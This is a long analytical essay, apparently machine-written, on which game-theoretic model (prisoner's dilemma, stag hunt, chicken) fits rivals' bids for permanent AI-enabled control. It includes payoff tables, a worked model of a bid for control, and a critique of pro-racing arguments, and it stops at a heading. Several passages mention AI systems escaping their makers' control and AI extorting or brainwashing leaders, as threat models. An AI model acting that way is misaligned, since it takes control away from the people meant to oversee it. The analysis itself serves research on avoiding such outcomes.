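# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game describes preventing AI-enabled lock-in

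## Lock-in and the three games

Lock-in means that one actor has entrenched its control or its values so firmly that others can no longer undo them. The actor might be a government, a company or a small group inside either. Writers on artificial intelligence use the word for the worry that advanced AI might remove the weaknesses that brought down past empires and dictatorships, so that whoever gained control while such AI was arriving could keep it permanently.

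Rivals of a would-be permanent ruler can resist, agree with the other side that neither will try, or make a bid of their own first. Their choice depends on how much they would gain by winning and how much they fear someone else's victory. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has three simple models for such situations: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. In much of the public argument about AI, people assume the prisoner's dilemma applies. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that on plausible assumptions the race to build advanced AI is a stag hunt instead. The disagreement matters because a policy that works in one of these games can fail or backfire in another.

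### How AI could make control permanent

Definitions of lock-in vary in how much they require. *What is lock-in?* compares several, including a very broad one by Stafforini and Vandermerwe from 2023, which counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, even if nobody chose it or controls anything. The physicist Jess Riedel's 2021 definition is much narrower. It requires a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In Riedel's version, that agency is an artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in all areas) whose values never change. For a contest between rivals, the useful definition lies between these two. Somebody, possibly a human, must hold control, and the others must have lost the power to reverse it.

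AI could make such control last by ending rulers' dependence on other people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders or plot against a ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can hardly ensure its human supporters never waver, whereas permanent loyalty would be much easier to obtain from AI supporters. A ruler whose army and civil service consisted of such systems would have little to fear from a mutiny or a general strike. These systems could also search vast amounts of data for dissenters.

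Succession is another obstacle to lock-in, because dictators die and even devoted heirs reinterpret what the founder wanted. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends as the best extended discussion of the subject, describes how AI could remove this obstacle. People could write down a detailed set of goals, or build them into an AI system, and store the result digitally. Software can be copied exactly, and error correction can repair faulty copies, so an institution run by such systems could keep checking itself against the original for as long as it had working hardware. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it might pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outside force stopped it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise describes storing and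 copying a whole regime, and adds that advanced AI might let people make binding commitments of indefinite length, which a leader could use to bind every successor.

The proviso about outside forces covers rivals, who would be less of a threat to a regime whose lead in AI compounded. An actor that used its AI systems to improve AI would make faster progress, and could use the better systems to speed it up further. If rivals could not catch up by copying, stealing or buying the technology, a lead of some months might grow until only one side had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. No competitor would then be strong enough to overturn the regime from outside. How fast a lead compounds and how fast rivals can obtain the same technology are open questions, and much of the case that permanent control is possible depends on the answers.

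Evidence from existing systems supports only part of the argument. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different political regimes across ten stages of their lifecycle, from design to deployment. It reports that these systems can strengthen coercion and weaken accountability in democracies as well as autocracies, through choices like centralising large amounts of data and leaving gaps in oversight, even when the AI is not especially accurate or advanced. AI therefore already helps those in power control others, but the officials who run today's systems are people, and other people can still replace them.

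*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that in the long run AI will make authoritarian states less secure. The technology moves easily across borders. Autonomous AI agents could break a regime's laws and undermine it, and secret police can't frighten them into confessing. Automation would also leave more citizens out of work and disaffected, and the race for AI would expose the regime to the booms and busts of the world economy. Much of this assumes that rulers will fail to align autonomous systems with their own values. If they do fail, they won't get a loyal army, but the result may be loss of control, where an AI system escapes the control of its makers and everyone else. If they succeed, disaffected citizens are also less of a threat, because a regime with automated police has less need of their consent.

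### Rivals, choices and payoffs

Most people think of the rivals as states, above all the United States and China. Firms can also be rivals, because a few of them hold the means of building the most capable systems. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. One of its examples of lopsided power is a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit. Rivals can also be factions within a state, such as a leader's inner circle or a security service. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, thinks a small elite could use AI to gain extreme power without a coup, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview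 with her. Hadshar argues that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that a group commanding a vast and fast AI workforce might bypass them.

The models reduce this to two players with two choices each. Each player either seeks control, meaning it makes a bid for permanent control, or holds back, without knowing what the other will choose. That leaves four possible outcomes, and each player assigns every outcome a payoff, a number for how good it is by that player's own standards. Game theorists label the payoffs with four letters, and *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* gives their customary names. R, the reward, is what a player gets when both hold back. T, the temptation, is what it gets when it alone seeks control. P, the punishment, is what it gets when both seek control. S, the sucker's payoff, is what it gets when it alone holds back.

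| | B holds back | B seeks control |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R, R | S, T |
| A seeks control | T, S | P, P |

In each cell A's payoff comes first.

Governments have reasoned in roughly these terms. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) reprints part of a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage (T); if Russia alone did, Russia would gain an offensive one (S); if both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted (P). The memorandum's writer recommended building and, as Jervis remarks, never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build (R).

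The games below are simplified to a single round, although states normally deal with each other repeatedly. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that a game is repeated in the relevant sense only if each round leaves the later rounds much as they were. A surprise attack fails this test, he argues, because it changes the options and payoffs that follow. A successful bid for permanent control fails it completely, since there may be no later round in which to punish the winner.

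### The payoffs and stories of the three games

Two ideas are enough to solve the games. A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone, though the outcome can still be bad for both. The numbers in the next three tables come from Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda on how advanced AI systems and their operators might fail to cooperate.

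In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in a serious crime but can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the silent partner gets a heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate one. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, and Clifton's numbers fit the story if each unit stands for a year in prison.

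| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B seeks control |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A seeks control | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by seeking control and −1 by holding back. If B seeks control, A gets −2 by also seeking it and −3 by holding back. A does better by seeking control in either case, so this is its dominant strategy, and the same is true of B. In the only equilibrium, both seek control and get −2 each, although both would prefer the −1 they would get if both held back. Two states would face this game if each most wanted to rule alone, next preferred that neither rule, and would rather fight for control than let the other take it unopposed.

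The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters have surrounded a stag, and if everyone stays at his post, they all eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a passing rabbit eats a little, but the stag escapes through the gap and those who stayed get nothing. Here R is the best payoff, and P still exceeds S.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B seeks control |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
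| A seeks control | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither strategy is dominant. A does best to hold back if B holds back (3 against 2) and to seek control if B seeks it (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual control-seeking are therefore both equilibria, even though every player prefers mutual restraint. The formal conditions are R > T, R > P and P > S, which leave open whether T is larger than P. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's version in *The Stag Hunt*, a hare hunter's catch does not depend on what the others do, so T and P are equal. Skyrms also admits cases where a lone hare hunter does slightly better for lack of competition, as in Clifton's table, because the tension between risk and mutual benefit stays the same. Applied to bids for control, the game describes two rivals who would each rather live in a world that nobody dominates than try to dominate it, perhaps because trying is so dangerous,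 but who would each seek control if the other did.

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. If only one swerves, that driver is shamed and the other is a hero. If both swerve, neither reputation suffers much, and if neither does, they crash. Each driver's order of preference is T > R > S > P. Oye adds in a footnote that these preferences strike most mature observers as perverse, since nobody forced the drivers to play.

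| Chicken | B holds back | B seeks control |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A seeks control | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each player now wants to do the opposite of what the other does. There are two equilibria in which one player seeks control and the other holds back, and the game doesn't determine which player does which. Clifton mentions a third, in which both choose at random. With these payoffs, if A seeks control with probability p, B can expect −p from holding back and (1 − p) − 10p from seeking control. These are equal when p is 1/10, so if both players randomise this way, they collide one time in a hundred on average. For rivals in AI, a collision would be a contest so destructive that even submitting to the other side would have been better.

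### Greed, fear and the remedies

Two questions about a player are enough to tell the three games apart. The first is whether it would seek control if it were sure the rival would hold back. If so, T exceeds R, and the player has the motive game theorists call greed. The second is whether it would seek control if it were sure the rival would too. If so, P exceeds S, and the motive is fear.

| | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
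|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | present (1) | present (1) |
| Stag hunt | absent (−1) | present (1) |
| Chicken | present (1) | absent (−9) |

The figures in brackets are the differences in Clifton's tables. "Greed" and "fear" are technical terms here, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* warns that they refer to differences between payoffs and imply nothing about anyone's feelings. The ordinary meanings of both words are misleading. A government that wants to run the world out of benevolence has greed in this sense if it would make its bid against a rival that was holding back. The drivers in chicken may be terrified of the crash, but that is a reason to swerve, whereas fear in the technical sense is a reason to press on.

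Jervis made the same distinction when he wrote that in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the stag hunt, there are "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect". He and Glenn Snyder did much to bring these games into the study of international politics. Snyder's 1971 article, *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics*, reviewed how the two games apply to relations between states. Kenneth Waltz had already introduced the stag hunt to the field in a 1959 book, borrowing Rousseau's parable. Jervis then compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma and showed that a conflict becomes chicken when its costs are so high that both sides rank mutual defection last.

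His main subject was the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that strong could also raid coasts, cut off trade and seize colonies, so Germany had reason to worry whatever the British intended. States can therefore fear each other even when none of them is greedy. AI built for protection would create the same problem, since a system good enough to defeat a rival's bid for control might give its owner most of what it needed to make its own.

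The two questions sort the games correctly only if both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual attempts (R > P). If P exceeds R, the game is deadlock, and there is nothing to negotiate. Oye's example is two superpowers that both prefer an arms race to arms control, and he counts a game as deadlocked even if only one side has that preference. At the other extreme is harmony, in which neither player is moved by greed or fear and both hold back without any agreement. Oye's example is the pure economic liberal, who wants open borders for trade whatever other countries do. Two rivals would also be in harmony if both knew for certain that any bid for control would destroy them both.

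For a game to count as a social dilemma, Clifton also requires that players prefer mutual restraint to a coin toss between winning and losing (2R > T + S). This usually holds with ordinary stakes. But a player who valued permanent control highly enough might prefer the coin toss, even in a game with the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma.

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which game two rivals are playing. If they are racing for control, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt where trust has failed, or a deadlock where both are content to race. Oye passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider whether a conflict is deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest, and whether cooperation is harmony before asking how they resisted the temptation to defect.

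Each game calls for a different remedy because the players' motives differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by seeking control even if its rival keeps its word, so restraint requires enforcement, meaning that others make seeking control unprofitable by penalizing or preventing it. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of national defence, which the state funds through taxes because citizens will not pay for it voluntarily. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating a partner who holds back, so the players need assurance, meaning evidence that lets each expect the other to hold back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that a treaty between such players would not, strictly speaking, need enforcing. In chicken, a player gives way only when it believes that the other will not. This makes commitment valuable, meaning a step that visibly removes a player's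 own option to back down, but the result is catastrophic if both players take that step at once.

Applying the wrong remedy can do harm. A promise of restraint calms a rival that acts only from fear, but a rival motivated by greed learns from it that it can seek control without competition. An irrevocable commitment to seek control may win a game of chicken, but in a stag hunt it gives a player that would have held back a good reason to seek control too.

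## How the payoffs decide which game is played

Choosing between enforcement, assurance and commitment requires working out the payoffs first, a step writers on AI often skip. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, matches games to kinds of situation: races for capability are prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship is chicken, and the adoption of safe practices is a stag hunt. In one scenario, the model plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state whose main rival is also developing autonomous weapons, and is told the result of each combination of choices. Whoever writes a test scenario can set the payoffs, but real rivals' payoffs depend on what they want and how dangerous they think a bid for lock-in would be.

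*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a payoff matrix for the view that racing to artificial general intelligence serves a country's own interest, and the matrix is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper rejects the assumptions behind it, arguing that racing increases several risks, that the gains may be smaller than supporters think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Someone who accepts these points has different payoffs and may be in a different game.

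### Racing and entrenching are separate decisions

Most published models concern the decision to race, meaning to try to build powerful AI before a rival does. Using a lead to entrench control is a separate decision, and the winner of a race could decline to do it. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it never tried to use that monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* points out that it could in theory have done so, and that there was serious discussion of building up the arsenal and then threatening or carrying out a nuclear attack.

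Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists reasons why an actor with a decisive lead might not create a singleton. It might want only a limited amount of anything, or follow a decision rule that doesn't tell it to maximise. It might be confused or uncertain about its position, have trouble coordinating its own members, or find the drawbacks of a takeover too great. Bostrom's essay *What is a Singleton?* also distinguishes gaining a lead from using it when it warns of a state, elite or individual that obtains a decisive technological advantage and then uses it to harm the rest of humanity.

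Models of the race usually leave out the second step. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence with standard safety measures or to pause and maximize safety. The model includes the size of the winner's advantage as a variable, but the winner doesn't choose how to use it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the timing of deployment. Whoever deploys artificial general intelligence first automatically receives almost all of its economic value if the system is aligned, and suffers a global catastrophe along with everyone else if it isn't.

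A model of racing applies to lock-in only if it includes the probability that the winner could entrench itself, the probability that it would want to, and the value to each side of a world in which the winner left the others free. It should also account for what the losers could still do after the race ends and before control becomes permanent. Some bids for permanent control, such as a coup by a faction that already runs the country's AI systems, involve no race.

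The simplest repair is to discount the loss. Suppose a player loses L if a rival wins the race and entrenches itself, and nothing if the rival wins but doesn't entrench itself. If the player puts the probability of entrenchment at k, it should count its loss from a rival's victory as kL. Two states could therefore race even if neither wants to rule the other, as long as each suspects that the other might want to.

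### A model of the bid itself

The model below leaves out the race and starts with the bid for permanent control. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published paper. Two equally strong players each choose whether to hold back or seek control. Payoffs are measured relative to mutual restraint, which counts as zero. W is the value of winning permanent control, L is the size of the loss if the rival wins it, and D is the size of the loss from a catastrophe that strikes everyone. A catastrophe happens with probability q1 if one player seeks control and with probability q2 if both do. If both seek control and no catastrophe follows, each has an even chance of winning.

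| What happens | The player's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | R = 0 |
| The player alone seeks control | T = (1 − q1)W − q1·D |
| Both seek control | P = (1 − q2)(W − L)/2 − q2·D |
| The rival alone seeks control | S = −(1 − q1)L − q1·D |

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives some idea of what belongs in q1 and q2. It predicts that a race between superpowers would end in one of three ways: one side gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, AI systems escape human control, or the side that is behind sees that waiting will weaken its position and starts a major war by attacking the leader's AI programme. Loss of control and war are both shared catastrophes. War is possible even if only one side makes a bid, since the other may attack to stop it.

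Greed is present if T exceeds R, which means that (1 − q1)W must be larger than q1·D. Rearranged, the condition is

q1 < W/(W + D).

L does not appear in this condition because a player that makes its bid while the rival holds back runs no risk of being ruled by the rival. The prospect of that rule, however terrible, therefore gives the player no reason to break a truce it completely trusts.

Fear is present if P exceeds S. Subtracting one from the other gives

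P − S = (1 − q2)(W − L)/2 + (1 − q1)L − (q2 − q1)D.

If a second bid adds no danger, q1 = q2 = q. The last term is then zero, however large D is, and the rest simplifies to (1 − q)(W + L)/2. This is positive unless catastrophe is certain, so a player that expects its rival to seek control does better by seeking it too. Fear can disappear only if q2 is sufficiently larger than q1. Chicken is therefore possible only when two simultaneous bids are more dangerous than one, and the same is true of harmony as long as a single bid might succeed.

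With W = L = 1 and D = 9, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and greed is present when q1 is below 1/10. Changing only the two probabilities can produce four different games.

| q1 | q2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 | −2.25 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.7 | −1.4 | Chicken |
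| 0.20 | 0.40 | −1 | 0 | −3.6 | −2.6 | Harmony |

In the first row, a lone bidder has a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 9, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If both players bid, the chances of winning and losing cancel out because W and L are equal, leaving a 10% chance of losing 9, or −0.9. A player that holds back while its rival bids has a 95% chance of losing 1 and a 5% chance of losing 9, which comes to −1.4. Each player would therefore rather bid, whether or not its rival does.

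The prisoner's dilemma and chicken have the same q1, but the second bid adds five percentage points of danger in the prisoner's dilemma and 25 in chicken. With q1 at 5%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken when q2 reaches about 16%, because from that point a player prefers the rival's rule to a contest. With q1 at 20%, the stag hunt becomes harmony when q2 reaches about 29%.

A player's view of its rival matters as much as the technology. Suppose that in the chicken case L rises from 1 to 9, so that permanent rule by the rival is as bad as a catastrophe. T and R stay at 0.5 and 0, but P falls to −5.5 and S falls further, to −9. Giving way is now the worst outcome, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma, although neither probability has changed. This happens once L passes about 3.2. A state that rated a rival's permanent rule at 9 would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if it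 believed that a rival who won the race had only a little more than a one-in-three chance of entrenching itself. In the harmony case, the same rise in L adds fear but not greed, which produces a stag hunt.

Deadlock, where P is above R, can occur in this model when the gain from winning (W) is much larger than the loss from defeat (L). For example, if W = 3, L = 1, D = 9 and both probabilities are 5%, P is 0.5, and both players would rather fight for control than share the world. Deadlock can't occur when W and L are equal, because P is then −q2·D.

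Whether a situation counts as deadlock can also depend on whether the payoffs include the risk of catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In a single round, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6, so two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. But unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, a player expects 59 if both are always safe and (1 − p) × 68 if both are always unsafe, where p is the maximum level of that risk. Once p exceeds about 13%, mutual safety is better, so a game that looks like deadlock in each round is a social dilemma over the whole race.

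### An earlier derivation from perceived benefits and harms

An essay in the 2018 Acheson Prize issue of the Yale Review of International Studies was an early attempt to work out which game applies from the factors that determine the payoffs. It considers two states, in practice the United States and China, that must decide whether to keep an agreement on developing AI. Their payoffs depend on how large each thinks the benefits and harms of AI would be, how capable each thinks both sides are of producing beneficial AI, and how each expects the agreement to distribute the benefits. Because these are all perceptions, the two governments could disagree about which game they are in.

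If both states keep the agreement, each expects its share of the joint benefits minus the expected harm from the joint project. If one cheats, it also expects the benefits and harms of its own secret project, while the other keeps its share but bears the extra danger. If both abandon the agreement, each gets only the benefits of its own project but is exposed to the harms of both projects.

The essay's example of chicken shows why a second project can matter so much. Each state values beneficial AI at 10 and harmful AI at −9. A national project has an even chance of producing either one, while the joint project has a 90% chance of success and the states split the benefits equally. Each state then gets 3.6 from mutual cooperation, 4.1 from cheating alone, −0.9 from being cheated and −4 from mutual defection. Mutual defection is the worst outcome because two national projects could go wrong,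 and q2 might be well above q1 for the same reason.

The essay's example of a stag hunt is actually a game of harmony, because neither greed nor fear is present. The essay sets the benefit at 7 and the harm at 17, which gives the first state 0.19 if both cooperate, −4.81 if it cheats alone, −4.91 if the other cheats alone and −10.1 if both defect. It should therefore keep the agreement even if it knows that the other state is cheating, since −4.91 is better than −10.1. The second state should do the same, since −7.49 is better than −10.4. The essay also describes cooperation in the stag hunt as a dominant strategy, which is true only of harmony.

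The difficulty comes from the formulas, in which a rival's success harms a state only by making it less safe. A state that has been cheated still receives its full share of the joint benefits, and no term corresponds to L. Without such a term, a state that values the agreement has a reason to leave a broken agreement (fear) only if it would also gain by breaking one that the other side was keeping (greed). A stag hunt requires fear without greed, so it is impossible unless the agreement itself does more harm than good. A model of lock-in has to include the harm of living under the winner.

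A model of AI-enabled lock-in also has to treat shares differently from the Yale essay. In the essay, a cheater keeps its share of the joint benefits, so offering it a bigger share does nothing to reduce greed. A successful bid for permanent control would replace the whole arrangement, including the bidder's share, so a player that gains more from sharing has more to lose by gambling on such a bid.

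### What a rival's victory would cost

L is large when the winner would use its power for things the loser detests, or would treat the loser badly. One example of a high estimate is the AI company Anthropic's view that the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI is among the greatest threats to a successful transition. Someone who expected a foreign winner to govern much like their own side might put L close to zero.

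*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) measures the same attitude with a number called enmity. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model with W = L = 1 and D = 9 corresponds to an enmity of only 0.2, because the gap in value between a rival's success and a team's own is a fifth of the gap between a disaster and the team's own success. Raising L to 9 raises enmity to 1. An enmity above 1 would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's success, a case the paper leaves aside.

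Their paper models a race that no team can stay out of. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that team's level of safety. Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If enmity is 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If enmity is 0.5, both choose complete safety. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states competing to deploy a technology that endangers both. How far they cut corners also depends on enmity, as well as on their relative technical knowledge and how much performance they must give up for safety.

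Hostility between rivals may change the probabilities as well as L, with opposite effects on fear. A higher L makes it worse to stand aside while the rival wins. But if hostile rivals also take less care when they compete, q2 rises, which makes joining in more dangerous. The model with fixed probabilities includes only the first effect. Less hostility would lower the chance of catastrophe in any contest that took place, however it affected the type of game.

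Rivals whose values look similar don't necessarily find it easier to share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of two people who agree that worship is what matters but worship different deities, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either believer can probably strike a better bargain with the environmentalist than with the other believer, because the believer and the environmentalist want different things from the world, while no single act of worship can serve both deities. Two governments that each want to lead the world may be in the believers' position. L depends on how much of what a player values would survive in the world its rival would build.

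### Whether a share is enough

W depends on how much more a player values sole control than a secure share. Let sole control be worth 1 to a player, a catastrophe 0, and a safe half share u. If the rival holds back, the player can keep u or gamble on getting 1 with probability 1 − q1, where q1 is the risk of catastrophe. The gamble is worth taking only if q1 is below 1 − u. A player that values twice the resources exactly twice as much has u = 0.5 and should accept any risk below 50%. A player that gets nearly all it wants from half the resources might have u = 0.95 and should refuse any risk above 5%.

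This is the earlier condition for greed in different units. When payoffs are measured relative to the shared outcome, W is 1 − u and D is u, so W/(W + D) is again 1 − u. In the four cases with W = 1 and D = 9, the player values half the world at 90% of the value of the whole.

If AI makes the world vastly richer, there is reason to expect u to be high. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers how a thousandfold increase in total resources would affect greed. A player's gains can be measured by the natural logarithm of its resources, so that every doubling counts the same. A player that starts with half of today's resources then gains 6.9 from getting half of the enlarged total and 7.5 from getting 90% of it. Even if a catastrophe merely put the player back where it started, the larger share would not be worth a risk above 8%. Most catastrophes would be much worse, which lowers the acceptable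 risk further. The essay adds that trying to take nearly everything invites opposition and conflict, while a division that looks fair is more likely to win support.

Growth helps less with desires for rank or domination. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that status is relative but says abundance would soften the problem. It concedes that the value some people place on power over others is harder to deal with. More wealth can't give two rivals supremacy over each other. Forethought gives other examples of selfish desires that have no limit. Someone might collect galaxies for their own sake, want ever more shrines to themselves, or insist on grander art than a cosmic rival has. Altruists can be just as hard to satisfy. If every additional happy life matters as much as the last, half of the universe is worth only half as much as the whole.

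Abundance might even make such wants more prominent, because people rich enough to have satisfied the desires that level off would want more resources only for the desires that don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that a bargain made now might satisfy many people by securing the goods they need most, whereas the same people could be much harder to satisfy once they are very rich. If so, u is higher before the transition to advanced AI than after it, which is a reason to negotiate early.

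The division can also be unequal. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a bargain between people with ordinary moral views and a smaller group of utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. The first group gets the Milky Way, the second gets all the other galaxies within reach, and each ends up with a future close to the best it can imagine. Rivals might also find uses of the same resources that serve both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members have plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such bargains to be harder when both sides want to turn as many resources as possible into something very specific, since any compromise would then leave each side with much less of what it wants.

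The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Each side has an expected value of 50 if they fight, but both get 60 for certain if the welfarists use only the methods that disturb nature least. The essay argues that such gains exist whenever two sets of values aren't complete opposites.

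The comparison there is between sharing and an even fight, or R against P. It gives the two sides a reason to avoid deadlock, but it doesn't remove greed, which would require R to exceed T. A player that could win uncontested would compare the 60 from sharing with the value of complete control. If complete control were worth 100, the player would keep to the compromise only if the risk of catastrophe from a lone bid were above 40%.

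All of this assumes that the share is safe, which promises alone wouldn't ensure. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that defence might permanently have the upper hand over attack, especially once people have settled many star systems. Whoever held a star system could then keep it indefinitely, and a division between rivals could last as long as one ruler's monopoly. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible. It also warns that one party could extort another by threatening to do things the victim abhors, and leaves open whether a legal system that reliably prevented this would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

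Even moderate insecurity makes a player that would otherwise be content with its share willing to risk much more for sole control. Suppose half the world is worth 0.95 to the player, but it has a 10% chance of later losing that half and being left with nothing. The share is then worth 0.855, and the risk of catastrophe the player would accept for sole control rises from 5% to 14.5%.

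## The prisoner's dilemma and enforcement

The case for racing towards superintelligence usually assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, that the risk is bearable, and that nobody can enforce restraint. Together these assumptions describe a prisoner's dilemma. Each side has reason to race out of greed, because the prize is huge and the risk acceptable, and out of fear of living under the winner. Without enforcement, nothing restrains either motive. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up the popular version as "if we don't build it, then they will" and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner as an example. Aschenbrenner sets out the full argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness on why the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence before China.

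### The three premises

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, when its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. A few months might be enough, he thinks, if AI improved very quickly. He argues that the leader could even disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines with better sensors, sabotaging its weapons with tiny drones and mass-producing interceptors for its missiles. A dictator with such an advantage could also lock in his rule at home with robotic police and soldiers.

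The political scientist James Fearon disputes the part about nuclear weapons in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that a disarming strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time, without a realistic test beforehand. The defender could also respond in many ways, such as disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, deploying decoys, choosing its moves at random or, if missile defence became very good, smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its few nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority hasn't persuaded it to stop developing more.

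If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed loser keeps its territory and its government, so W and L are both smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes. A good deal of lock-in would still be possible, because this argument doesn't protect countries without nuclear weapons or citizens whose own government is entrenching itself. A threat to destroy cities may also be hard to believe when the stake is a share of a vastly richer world rather than national survival. Fearon admits that he has no reply to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so a state might act on its fear of a disarming strike even if one were impossible.

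By Aschenbrenner's own account, whether the risk is bearable depends on the size of the lead. A leader two years ahead could pause for six months at a critical stage or divert computing power to safety research, but one only two months ahead would have no margin. He warns that a narrow victory would probably be pyrrhic. In the model of a bid for control, greed requires q1 to be below W/(W + D), and he is relying on a long lead to keep q1 that low.

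Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the assumptions behind the race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger of war. He expects tremendous incentives for first strikes, because a state that is falling behind will have little time to disable the leader's computers. The risk therefore tends to grow with the prize, so anyone who stresses the size of the prize can't treat the risk as fixed. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

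Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful because "breakout" would be too easy. A signatory could secretly start a crash programme and win before anyone reacted. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a cheat who built more would have gained little. A world with no warheads would be much less stable, since whoever built the first few would dominate it. An AI treaty would be unstable for the same reason if a lead of months is decisive.

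Yet his own plan relies on enforcement. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on proliferation. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he says American military power ultimately underwrote. So he is claiming that equals can't enforce restraint on each other, but that a winner could enforce it on losers. But if no treaty can restrain a rival that might break out, none could restrain the United States once it had done so. China would have to rely on American goodwill, and the deal would lower its L only as far as it trusted the United States to keep its promise.

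### The RAND model

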